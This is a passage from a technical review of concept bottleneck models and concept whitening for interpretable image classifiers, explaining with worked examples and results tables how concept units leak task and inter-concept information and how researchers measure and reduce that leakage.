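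The concept labels may contribute only modestly because, unlike in a CBM, they directly adjust only Q. They can affect other weights only indirectly, as the rest of the network adapts to the new axes. In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own extension of the method and suggest letting the concept loss also train the rest of the network to separate the concepts more strongly.

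### Uncorrelated axes can still share information

Whitening removes correlation, which measures only how well a straight line relates two quantities. Two axes can be uncorrelated while one determines the other completely. Let z₁ follow a standard normal distribution, and let

z₂ = (z₁² − 1)/√2

Both z₁ and z₂ have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance is the average of (z₁³ − z₁)/√2, which is zero because positive and negative values of z₁ cancel out. The pair is therefore already white, and a whitening layer would have nothing to correct. Yet anyone who knows z₁ can calculate z₂. For example, z₂ is 2.12 when z₁ is 2 or −2, and −0.71 when z₁ is 0.

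A linear probe predicting z₂ from z₁ alone would do no better than guessing the mean, but a small nonlinear network could predict it almost perfectly. The layers after the whitening layer are nonlinear, so they could use this information too. Zero correlation guarantees independence only in special cases, such as when all the units jointly follow a normal distribution. Concept scores can therefore still leak information after whitening, as *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found.

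### Concepts that occur together

For some concepts, zero correlation is the wrong target. Airplanes often appear with sky, so accurate scores for "airplane" and "sky" should be correlated. Suppose 10% of images show an airplane, 40% show sky, and every image with an airplane also shows sky. The correlation between the two labels is about 0.41, so two uncorrelated axes can't both match their labels exactly.

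The size of the problem depends on the correlation, ρ. The best average correlation that two uncorrelated axes can have with their own labels is

(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ)) / 2

For ρ = 0.41, each axis has a correlation of 0.98 with its own concept's label, so separating the axes barely weakens their match to the concepts. For ρ = 0.9, that correlation falls to 0.85, and each axis would also have a correlation of 0.53 with the other concept's label. Whitening is therefore a reasonable approximation for concepts that sometimes appear together, but a poor one for concepts that nearly always do.

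Concepts are often strongly correlated in research datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, point out that many attribute labels in CUB, the bird dataset, are highly correlated. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists the assumption that concepts are independent as one of the five most important limitations of supervised concept learning.

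Concepts can have separate directions even if they are statistically related. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) gives the example of hair length and gender, which are different concepts but often go together in photographs of faces. Its definition requires, roughly, that a small change in one concept alter the image in a direction orthogonal to the effect of a small change in the other, however often the two occur together. Whitening can't make this distinction because it depends only on how activations vary across a dataset.

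Chen and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed a looser version of their method, which would sort concepts into general topics and remove correlations only between topics. The covariance matrix would then be block-diagonal, with non-zero entries only in square blocks along the diagonal, one per topic. "Airplane" and "sky" could share one block, and "bed" and "pillow" another. The drawback is that each concept would be guaranteed only a group of axes shared with related concepts, rather than its own axis uncorrelated with all the others.

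Later studies have mostly kept full whitening and changed how the method chooses or shapes the axes. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used 9,173 photographs of crops and weeds, whose concepts form a family tree, in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*. When they plotted images against the axes for two varieties of apple, Melrose and Fuji, plain whitening put nearly all the images in the same corner of the plot. The original experiments had been more encouraging, since the images that most activated the "bus" and "car" axes showed the correct vehicle.

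Dai and colleagues' version changes the rotation so that images of a parent concept also activate the axes of its children. It also adds a loss that pushes sibling concepts apart while keeping them closer to each other than to more distantly related concepts. In their plots, the new rotation alone separated the two apples better. Separating apples as a whole from weeds as a whole also required the added loss, which acts on the activations themselves and so can do more than rotate the axes. Classification accuracy stayed at about 69% throughout.

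Barton and colleagues came closer to the idea this report examines by giving each general concept, such as "beak", its own group of axes. Some axes represent labelled types, such as "hooked beak", and at least one is free to represent unlabelled types. When they left out the label for birds with a blue nape (the back of the neck) but kept the images in the general nape group, the free axis picked out birds with a consistent nape colour that no label covered. All the axes are still uncorrelated, even within a group, so the method doesn't relax whitening as the block-diagonal proposal would.

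The grouping helped most where the concepts were closely related. On the bird dataset CUB, with 36 detailed concepts and the new layer at layer 7 of ResNet18, the average AUROC of a concept's axis was 0.822, compared with 0.670 for plain whitening. On COCO objects, where the groups were as distinct as animals and food, the advantage mostly disappeared in deeper layers. The grouped axes also did better than the concept units of a CBM built on the same network, with 0.82 versus 0.77 on CUB and 0.87 versus 0.78 on COCO. Plain whitening did worse than the CBM on CUB. Most losses in classification accuracy were below 2%, and all were below 5%.

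Other researchers have had trouble getting plain whitening to work even on simple images. Mahinpei and colleagues tried to align two axes of a small network with the handwritten digits 1 and 2. In most attempts, one axis reached an AUROC above 0.8 while the other didn't improve. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested whitening on simple synthetic data, including computer-generated pictures of shapes. They measured how much more each concept's representation revealed about the other concepts than its true labels did. CBM units carried the least surplus information. Whitened units carried at least as much as units from methods that had no concept labels, even when the concepts were independent in the data.

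## How concept units come to carry other information

The hypothetical spur unit, whose first decimal indicated hardened bone, is an example of leakage. The extra information can be about the task label (task leakage) or another concept (inter-concept leakage).

Ordinary CBM training doesn't prevent concept units from carrying other information. The concept loss measures only how well a unit predicts its own concept, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit could do this well while encoding the entire image. The bottleneck limits how many numbers reach the label predictor, but each number can carry more than its concept. For example, scores of 0.97 and 0.99 both mean "present", so the difference between them can encode something else. Whether it does, and whether the label predictor uses it, depends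 on how engineers train the two halves of the model.

### Joint training

Joint training directly encourages leakage because the task error adjusts the encoder's weights. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both features, so the true concept labels can't distinguish them. But the encoder can learn to score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

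An invented example shows how little this can raise the concept loss. Suppose every animal scores 0.99 for both fur and tail. Measured by cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer), the concept loss is about 0.02 per image. The task loss is 0.69, because the label predictor can only give cat and dog 50% each. Now let cats score 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for tail, and dogs the reverse. The concept loss rises to 0.04, and concept accuracy is still perfect. A label predictor that multiplies the difference between the scores by 200 can now name the animal with 98% confidence, which cuts the task loss to 0.02. With λ = 1, the total loss falls from 0.71 to 0.06.

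Raising λ increases the penalty for leakage, but leakage can still lower the total loss. A gap of 0.01 and a weight of 400 would give the same predictions with about half the extra concept loss. In practice, noise in the scores and limits on weight size make very small gaps hard to use.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports strong leakage in knee CBMs with only one concept unit each. For comparison, the researchers gave the radiologists' true rating of the same concept to a label predictor that never saw the x-ray. The table shows the RMSE for the severity grade.

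| Source of the concept values | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM (λ = 1) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True ratings | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. Its single unit must have carried a lot of information about the grade itself, because even the most informative true rating gave an error of 0.59.

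Weak concept supervision makes this leakage worse. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, simulated a task whose label was "yes" when at least one of two concepts was present. When supervision was weak (λ = 0.01), the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the task label than like the concept. They also list three other causes of leakage: an incomplete concept set, concept representations with too much capacity, and a label predictor of the wrong form.

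A label predictor of the wrong form can cause leakage even when the concepts fully determine the label. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and the predictor can only add up weighted scores and compare the total with a threshold. No such predictor works on true values of 0 and 1. Joint training can get round this by adjusting the scores:

| Concepts present | First unit | Second unit | Total | Label |
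|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | no |
| First only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | yes |
| Second only | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | yes |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | no |

Every score still rounds to the right value, and a threshold of 1.2 now gives the right label. But the first unit also reveals the second concept, because its score is 0.55 instead of 0.9 when both concepts are present.

### Training without a task signal

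Results from Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that concept units carry some extra information about the task even in sequential training, where the encoder learns from concept labels alone. The researchers expected no such leakage and judged their sequential models to be about level with the true ratings. But for each of the ten concepts, the sequential model's error was equal to or lower than that of the true rating, by up to 0.09. Part of this difference may be harmless detail, since a continuous score can separate a large spur from a small one that got the same rating.

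A soft score leaks information even without any task signal, because it reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) show this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using points on a plane that form four clusters. In the simplest case, the encoder's boundary is the horizontal line at height 0, and its score is σ(height).

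| Centre of cluster | Concept | Task label | Score at centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | absent | 0 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | absent | 1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | present | 0 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | present | 1 | 0.88 |

The concept gives no information about the task label, because each of its values occurs equally often with both labels. But a point's score identifies its cluster and therefore its label. Lockhart and colleagues trained a small neural network as the encoder and predicted each point's label from the three points with the most similar scores. They were right 86% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the scores were rounded.

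Independent training uses the same encoder, so its scores hold the same extra information. But its label predictor trains on true concept labels of 0 and 1, so it never learns that 0.12 and 0.27 mean different things. A probe fitted to the scores could still extract the information. A little may also reach the output by accident, because a predictor trained on whole values usually gives an intermediate answer for an intermediate score. This may be why Margeloiu and colleagues' independent models had a lower error than the true ratings for six of the ten knee concepts, though by 0.05 at most.

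### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage under sequential training with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5". If all ten digits are equally common, the true concept labels settle the answer for the 4s and 5s. The other eight digits all have the same concept labels, and half of them are odd, so a predictor can only guess. Its accuracy can't exceed

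0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

Mahinpei and colleagues made the test harder by removing every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so that neither concept was present in any image. A label predictor given the true concept labels could then do no better than 50% accuracy, but one trained on the encoder's soft scores reached 69%.

Lockhart and colleagues ran both versions, with 3 and 4 as the named digits, and compared soft scores with hard ones.

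| Images | Ceiling from true labels | Hard scores | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten digits | 60% | 59.6% | 64.2% |
| Named digits removed | 50% | 50.5% | 67.3% |

With all ten digits, the leak was modest. If the predictor classified every 3 and 4 correctly, it was right about 55% of the time on the rest. The leak may have been larger without the named digits because the encoder only had to output "no" for every image. Training therefore put little pressure on it to develop features specific to 3s and 4s, and its scores may have stayed closer to a crude summary of the whole image.

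Mahinpei and colleagues explain their own result in a similar way. They found the direction in pixel space along which their images varied most, and showed that an image's position along it was enough to predict whether the digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is a 4" score correlated with that position at −0.72, so it was a rough measure of the digit's overall appearance.

Concept scores can carry other information even when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through pixel space and labelled each image by the side it fell on. Soft scores for these concepts always predicted whether a digit was odd or even better than the hard labels did. The hard labels also became more useful as their number grew. This improvement comes from information in the true labels themselves, so it isn't leakage, but it shows that high task accuracy is poor evidence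 that the concepts are relevant to the task.

The form of a concept score affects how much other information it carries. In another simulation, predicting the task from the true values of three concepts gave an accuracy of 74.5%. A sequential model reached 95.9% when it passed on raw concept scores and 89.5% when it first compressed them into the range from 0 to 1. A network with direct access to the inputs reached 99.3%, so the raw scores had preserved nearly all the information the task required.

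Concept whitening didn't stop leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to classify whether a digit was less than 4. They tried to align one axis with the digit 1 and another with the digit 2, but assigned no axis to the digit 3. In a run where both aligned axes had an AUROC above 0.9, they trained a small second network on the output of one axis at a time. This second network could identify 1s, 2s and 3s from any axis with over 95% accuracy.

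A good AUROC and low correlations don't rule out leakage, partly because uncorrelated axes can still share information. The AUROC was also computed from a single summary of each axis's grid of values, while the small network, like the model's later layers, could use the whole grid. The test doesn't show that whitening increases leakage, because it might well succeed on an ordinary network too. The extra information also distorted the model's apparent reasoning. Its last layer gave the "1" axis a weight of 0.874 and the "2" axis 0.056, although the two digits matter equally to the task.

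### Incomplete concept sets

The digit task has an incomplete concept set. In the notation of information theory, this means that

I(Y; X | C) > 0

where the left-hand side is the information that the input X gives about the label Y once the concepts C are known. Espinosa Zarlenga considers this the usual situation outside the laboratory, because concept labels are expensive and people can't list in advance every concept that a task will need.

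If the concept units carry only concept values, the label predictor can't be more accurate than the best possible prediction from the true concept values. Any accuracy above that limit has to come from leakage or a side channel, so removing both brings accuracy down to the limit or below.

In another simulation by Mahinpei and colleagues, three independent quantities are each positive half the time, and the task is to say whether at least two are positive. The labelled concepts cover only the first two. When these agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the third quantity and the predictor has to guess. A predictor given only these two concepts can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.875. A joint CBM with only those two concept units passed 90% accuracy and had an AUROC of 0.999 at its best setting. Each unit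 predicted the sign of the missing quantity with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas a unit carrying only its own concept would have scored 0.5. When λ was large, task accuracy dropped well below that of an ordinary network.

Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled unit to represent the missing concept. It didn't do so reliably, and the two labelled units still predicted the missing concept with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Even when all three concepts were labelled, each unit still predicted the other concepts with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

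Information beyond the labelled concepts can improve accuracy considerably. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers on only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. An independent CBM identified 47.6% of the species correctly, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled units identified 73.3%. He argues that some leakage is worth having in such cases, provided that correcting a concept still changes the output as it should. Parisini and colleagues emphasise the danger, describing a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, training may encode that information in the score for tumour appearance, and a doctor reading the score wouldn't know to look for it there.

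### Hard scores

The simplest remedy is to round the scores, which turns both 0.97 and 0.99 into 1. In Havasi and colleagues' version, the label predictor learns from true concept labels. At test time, the model draws 200 sets of 0s and 1s according to the encoder's probabilities, predicts a label from each set, and averages the predictions.

This creates a new problem when concepts depend on each other. If an encoder can't determine whether an animal has fur or scales, it may give each a probability of 0.5. Drawing the two values separately then gives the animal both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, so each prediction depends on the values already drawn. Once the model has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near 0. They call this an autoregressive concept predictor. The table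 shows their results on CUB with all 112 concepts.

| Model | Photographs with every concept correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Soft scores, joint training (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft scores, sequential training | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Hard scores | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard scores, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model was almost as accurate as the leaky joint model. The 0.1% in the first row looks worse than it is, because a photograph counts only if the model gets all 112 concepts right. A model that got each concept right 96% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 1%. The comparison also slightly favours the hard models, because their label predictor had a hidden layer, while the soft models used a linear one.

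The main drawback is the extra computation. Havasi and colleagues report that training on CUB took about 4.6 hours for the autoregressive model, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. Hard scores also can't remove the limit that an incomplete concept set places on accuracy. For such cases, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of up to 100 unlabelled binary units, which brought accuracy back to that of the leaky joint model. The extra information still influences the output, but users can see how much the model relies on it and can make predictions without it.

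Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a concept, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which uncertainty about the concept was a clue to the label, and accuracy with hard scores fell to 52%. They then tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the encoder many times with different randomly chosen units switched off. They rounded the result of each run and then averaged the results, so the final score reflected how often the runs agreed. This recovered most of the loss, raising accuracy to 95% on that dataset, while accuracy on the digit task without the named digits stayed at 50%, as it should. The average is still a fraction and could in principle leak information, but it didn't noticeably do so in these tests.

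### Penalising surplus information

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores but train the model to remove whatever the concept doesn't explain. They set a target for each unit, +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and penalize the squared distance between the unit's value and its target. If a unit's values for two knees with spurs start at 3.4 and 2.6, the penalty pulls both towards 3. During training they add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit, which hides small differences that the label predictor might use.

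To measure what remained, they left some factors that could be relevant to the task out of the concept labels. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about these factors the units removed, beyond what the labels already did. The first two datasets below contain systematically varied images of objects, and the last two contain ordinary photographs.

| Dataset | Uncertainty removed: CBM | With strong penalty | Task accuracy: CBM | With strong penalty |
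|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (shapes in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the first two datasets, the penalty removed all the extra information that Almudévar and colleagues could detect, and task accuracy collapsed because the concepts carried little information about the task. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed almost none. Concept accuracy barely changed, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB.

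The estimate can miss leakage, as it did on Shapes3D with a weaker penalty. The units removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld factors, the colours of the floor and walls. Yet the model identified every shape correctly, while models that used only the concept values identified about 30%. Its units must have carried information about the shape itself, which the estimate didn't cover.

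### Restricting which concepts affect which answers

Leakage also requires a label predictor that can combine scores in unintended ways. In an ordinary CBM, every concept unit connects to every possible answer. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has the designer draw a graph of which concepts may influence which answers and which other concepts, and sets all other connections to zero. For mutually exclusive concepts, a softmax makes the scores sum to 1.

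They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, with a deliberately incomplete set of eight concepts. For example, "tops" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so the concept labels can't distinguish these. The highest accuracy possible from the true concept labels alone is 60%. An ordinary joint CBM reached 91%, and the restricted model reached 57%.

Kalampalikis and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. When every concept could affect every answer and no softmax forced the scores to add up to 1, accuracy was 30 points above the ceiling. Restoring the softmax cut the excess to about 8 points, with large variation between runs. Restricting the links from concepts to answers eliminated the excess, with or without the softmax. The units may still have carried other information, because this measure detects leakage only if it lifts accuracy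 above the ceiling. For example, three types of top that all depend on one score could occupy different ranges of that score.

Training took at most about 2.4 times as long as for an ordinary CBM. The larger drawback is that the designer must know how the concepts relate to the answers to build the graph, and a wrong graph may block useful connections. When the concept set is incomplete, the model also needs a side channel to reach competitive accuracy. Adding one raised accuracy on the clothing pictures to 92%.

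### Concept embedding models

Other researchers have gone the opposite way and given each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced a network that computes two vectors for each concept in an image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". From the two together it computes a probability p that the concept is present, and it passes this mixture to the label predictor:

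c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

The concept loss constrains only p. Suppose two birds both have white wings, with p = 1 and "present" vectors c⁺ of (2, 0.1) and (2, 0.9). If p depends mostly on the first number, the second can vary freely and give the label predictor information about the species. Rounding p to 0 or 1 wouldn't remove this information, because c⁺ would still differ from image to image. The experiments on CUB used vectors of 16 numbers, so each concept had far more spare capacity than a scalar unit.

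Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found this pattern in their own model. The vectors for "has white wings" formed two main groups, for birds with and without white wings, and clustered by species within each group. The extra capacity helped make the model more accurate than a network trained without concepts, by about 5 percentage points on a dataset of celebrity faces with only six labelled concepts.

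Direct measurements mostly show more leakage from vectors than from scalars. Skirzyński and colleagues scored the surplus information about the task at 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.052 for a CBM, though they trained each model only once. Almudévar and colleagues estimated that the embedding model's units removed 43% of the uncertainty about the withheld factors on MPI3D, compared with 28% for the CBM. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 27% and 19%. The two models were about equal on CUB, and the embedding model leaked slightly less on Shapes3D.

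Researchers disagree about what the extra information means. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained an embedding model on 28 of the CUB concepts, then fitted linear probes to its vectors to predict the other 84. The probes were 94.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for a rival design with unlabelled units, and the researchers took this as a sign that the embedding model's vectors were more interpretable. Parisini and colleagues argue instead that embedding models leak by design and favour accuracy over interpretability. The probe result can't resolve this disagreement, because bird attributes are so strongly correlated that the true values of the 28 concepts might predict many of the others just as well.

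## Measuring what a concept unit carries

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, because it treats scores of 0.97 and 0.99 as the same answer. Researchers therefore use information theory to compare the information in a unit with the information in the true concept label.

### Task leakage

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), the entropy in bits is

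H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is "yes" 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H(Y | A) is the average entropy remaining in Y once A is known. Mutual information is zero if A and Y are independent, and equals H(Y) if A determines Y.

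Parisini and colleagues use these quantities to define task leakage. For a concept with true value c, a unit with output ĉ and a task label y,

task leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

The formula subtracts I(c; y) because even a perfect unit for a relevant concept gives some information about the task. If a unit gives less information about the task than the true concept does, the score is zero, and Parisini and colleagues treat the shortfall as poor concept learning.

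Suppose a concept is independent of a balanced yes-or-no label, and its unit has only four outputs:

| Concept | Task label | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| absent | no | 0.1 |
| absent | yes | 0.2 |
| present | no | 0.8 |
| present | yes | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100% and the AUROC is 1. The true concept gives no information about the label, so I(c; y) = 0. But the unit's output identifies the label exactly, so I(ĉ; y) = H(y) = 1 bit. Task leakage is therefore 1, the highest possible score.

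Smaller scores can still matter. If the choice within each pair matched the label 75% of the time, an observer could guess the label from the unit with 75% accuracy, but task leakage would be only 0.19. However, a positive score can come from harmless detail, such as the size of a spur.

### Leakage between concepts

Parisini and colleagues define a similar score for each pair of concepts i and j:

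inter-concept leakage = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The subtracted term allows for concepts that really do occur together, such as airplanes and sky.

This score can be positive even if neither unit's output contains information about the other's concept. Suppose a second unit uses the same four outputs for another concept, independent of both the first concept and the label, so the first unit's output doesn't help predict it. Each unit's four outputs are equally likely, so its entropy is 2 bits. Both units encode the task label, so they share 1 bit, and inter-concept leakage is 1/2.

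Task leakage can therefore produce inter-concept leakage by itself, which may partly explain a result in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026). In a joint CBM trained to sort news articles into categories using a picture and a short text, units with more task leakage also tended to have more inter-concept leakage.

Moreau and colleagues also divided the units into three groups by how accurately they predicted their concept labels. The least accurate group had significantly more task leakage than the other two. Accurate units can still have leakage, as the four-output unit shows. The task loss may cause both the inaccuracy and the leakage by pulling a unit away from its concept and towards the task. The concept labels came from pretrained models, not from people.

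### What the leakage scores found

Parisini and colleagues tested their leakage scores on pairs of models that looked alike by ordinary measures. In one pair, both models classified computer-generated pictures of a shape in a room with perfect concept and task accuracy, but one was trained with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. When the researchers gave each label predictor the true concept values, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points below a label predictor trained on true values. The leakage scores correctly identified the worse model in this pair and in two others.

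Across eight datasets, the correlation between task leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The models in each dataset differed mainly in λ and in whether their units held probabilities or logits. Changing λ affects many properties of a model at once, so the correlations are weaker evidence that the scores can rank models trained in similar ways.

Parisini and colleagues also used the scores to measure the effect of each cause of leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values sometimes increased it again. The lowest leakage they could reach was higher for logits than for probabilities. Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving the label predictor the wrong form increased it in 7 of 9. Strong concept supervision generally didn't make up for the wrong form.

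### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had earlier measured surplus information by training small networks to extract it. For their oracle impurity score, they take each unit in turn, train a network to predict the true label of each concept from that unit alone, and put the AUROCs in a table. They then make a second table by predicting from the true concept labels instead of the units. For k concepts, the score is

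(2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the tables)

Suppose there are two concepts, and the first unit predicts the second concept with an AUROC of 0.9, while the first concept's true label predicts it with an AUROC of 0.5. If the other three entries match, the impurity score is 0.4. The pair of four-output units would score 0, because this method measures only information about labelled concepts, not about the task label.

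Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the impurity score on two artificial codes for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure code, a present concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1, and an absent one gets a random value between 0 and 0.05. The impure code divides each of these ranges into 16 bands and uses the choice of band to record which of the other four concepts are present. The score was 0.05 for the pure code and 0.23 for the impure one. Standard measures from research on disentanglement, which tries to separate the independent factors behind a dataset, barely differed between the two codes. One of these measures is based on estimating mutual information, and the researchers suspect that the estimate was too sensitive to its settings.

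The impure code scored 0.23 but should have scored about 0.75. Each of its units determines all five concepts, so a perfect predictor would reach an AUROC of 1 for every concept, while the true labels are only weakly correlated and would predict one another with an AUROC of about 0.58. The small networks must have missed most of the information, which lay in bands only 0.003 wide. A low impurity score may therefore mean only that the extra information was hard to extract.

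In another experiment, the score showed a problem that concept accuracy did not show. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained one CBM on pictures of simple shapes and another on copies in which the background colour usually indicated the correct answer. On new pictures without this clue, both models detected the concepts about equally well, but the model trained with coloured backgrounds did much worse on the task and its units were more impure.

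Whitened units were no purer than units from methods without concept labels. They appeared even more impure when the small networks could use an axis's whole grid of values instead of a single summary number.

Parisini and colleagues found that the oracle impurity score varied widely when they recalculated it for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks. The score was also about equally high for CBMs that leaked heavily and for CBMs with hard scores, which the researchers regard as free of leakage. This may be partly because the score counts any difference between the two tables, so a unit that detects its own concept poorly also looks impure.

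### Information beyond all the true concepts

Task leakage is a difference between two amounts of information, so losing information about the concept can cancel out gaining information about something else. Suppose a task has four equally common answers, which depend on one labelled concept and one unlabelled property. A unit that encoded the unlabelled property instead of its concept would carry 1 bit about the answer. The true concept also carries 1 bit, so task leakage would be 0.

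Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking how much the units add for someone who already knows all the true concept values:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This gives 1 bit in the example. Here ĉ and c stand for all the units and all the concepts together, so the measure can also detect a code spread over several units. For example, two units might each look like a coin flip, but match when the label is "yes" and differ when it is "no". Each unit alone gives no information about the label, and the units are independent of each other, so both of Parisini and colleagues' scores would be 0, even though a label predictor could recover the label by comparing the units.

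To estimate this quantity, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the concepts and the units together. They estimate each entropy from the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the first classifier always assigns that label a probability of 0.5 and the second always assigns it 0.8, the estimated entropies are 1 bit and 0.32 bits. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.68 bits.

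The method was tested on artificial data in which some input features determined the concepts and others leaked into the concept scores. Moving features from the leaking group to the other group should lower the leakage estimates. The estimates fell most consistently when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees. Random forests, another tree-based method, often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative. This can happen if the classifier with more inputs overfits and does worse on new data than the concepts-only classifier. A poor concepts-only classifier would instead make leakage look too large.

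The tests checked whether the estimates moved in the right direction, not whether they matched a known amount of leakage. In a preliminary experiment on trained joint CBMs, the estimate fell as λ rose, which agrees with Parisini and colleagues' results.

### Errors with continuous scores and vectors

Real concept scores can take far more than four values, and researchers have to estimate mutual information from a limited number of images. One method sorts the scores into bins and counts how often each label occurs in each bin. For the four-output unit, task leakage would be 0 with bins 0.5 wide, which put 0.1 and 0.2 together, but 1 with bins 0.1 wide, which separate them. Very narrow bins can exaggerate leakage. If no two images share a bin, each bin identifies one image and therefore its label, so even random noise appears to predict the label perfectly.

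Parisini and colleagues avoid fixed bins by using the distances between each data point and its three nearest neighbours. Moreau and colleagues fit smooth curves to the distribution of scores, which lets them use the estimate of task leakage as a training loss. This is risky because training could favour a code that the estimate misses, such as the paired coin flips.

Inter-concept leakage has a further problem because its formula divides by the entropy of the units. For continuous scores, the usual definition of entropy can be negative and depends on their scale. The result may therefore fall outside the range 0 to 1, and it may differ between logits and probabilities that carry the same information.

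The information in vectors is even harder to estimate. With 16 numbers per concept, even an image's nearest neighbours may be far away, which biases the estimate by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare the vectors of different concept embedding models, rather than subtracting an estimate for a single-number label from an estimate for a vector. Task accuracy was higher in models whose vectors carried more information about the task, but it didn't correlate with concept accuracy.

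Stronger concept supervision made the vectors more informative about their own concepts but also about other concepts, whereas in CBMs it generally reduced inter-concept leakage. On two of the five datasets, Parisini and colleagues also found that a vector revealed more about the task when it matched the true concept value, for example when a "present" vector came from an image where the concept was present. Training may encourage this because it sometimes replaces the predicted concept values with the true ones, so the model can improve its task accuracy by putting more task information in the matching vectors. An embedding model may therefore respond well to corrections even when its vectors leak heavily.

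### Low leakage in units that the output bypasses

Skirzyński and colleagues calculated the two scores from Parisini and colleagues for four models trained on the robot pictures with an incomplete concept set. One model was a probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. In a separate test, they rounded the models' concept predictions to "present" or "absent", which removes surplus information without changing any of the models' answers about concepts. The last column gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for robots whose predicted type was sensitive to the concept values.

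| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 |

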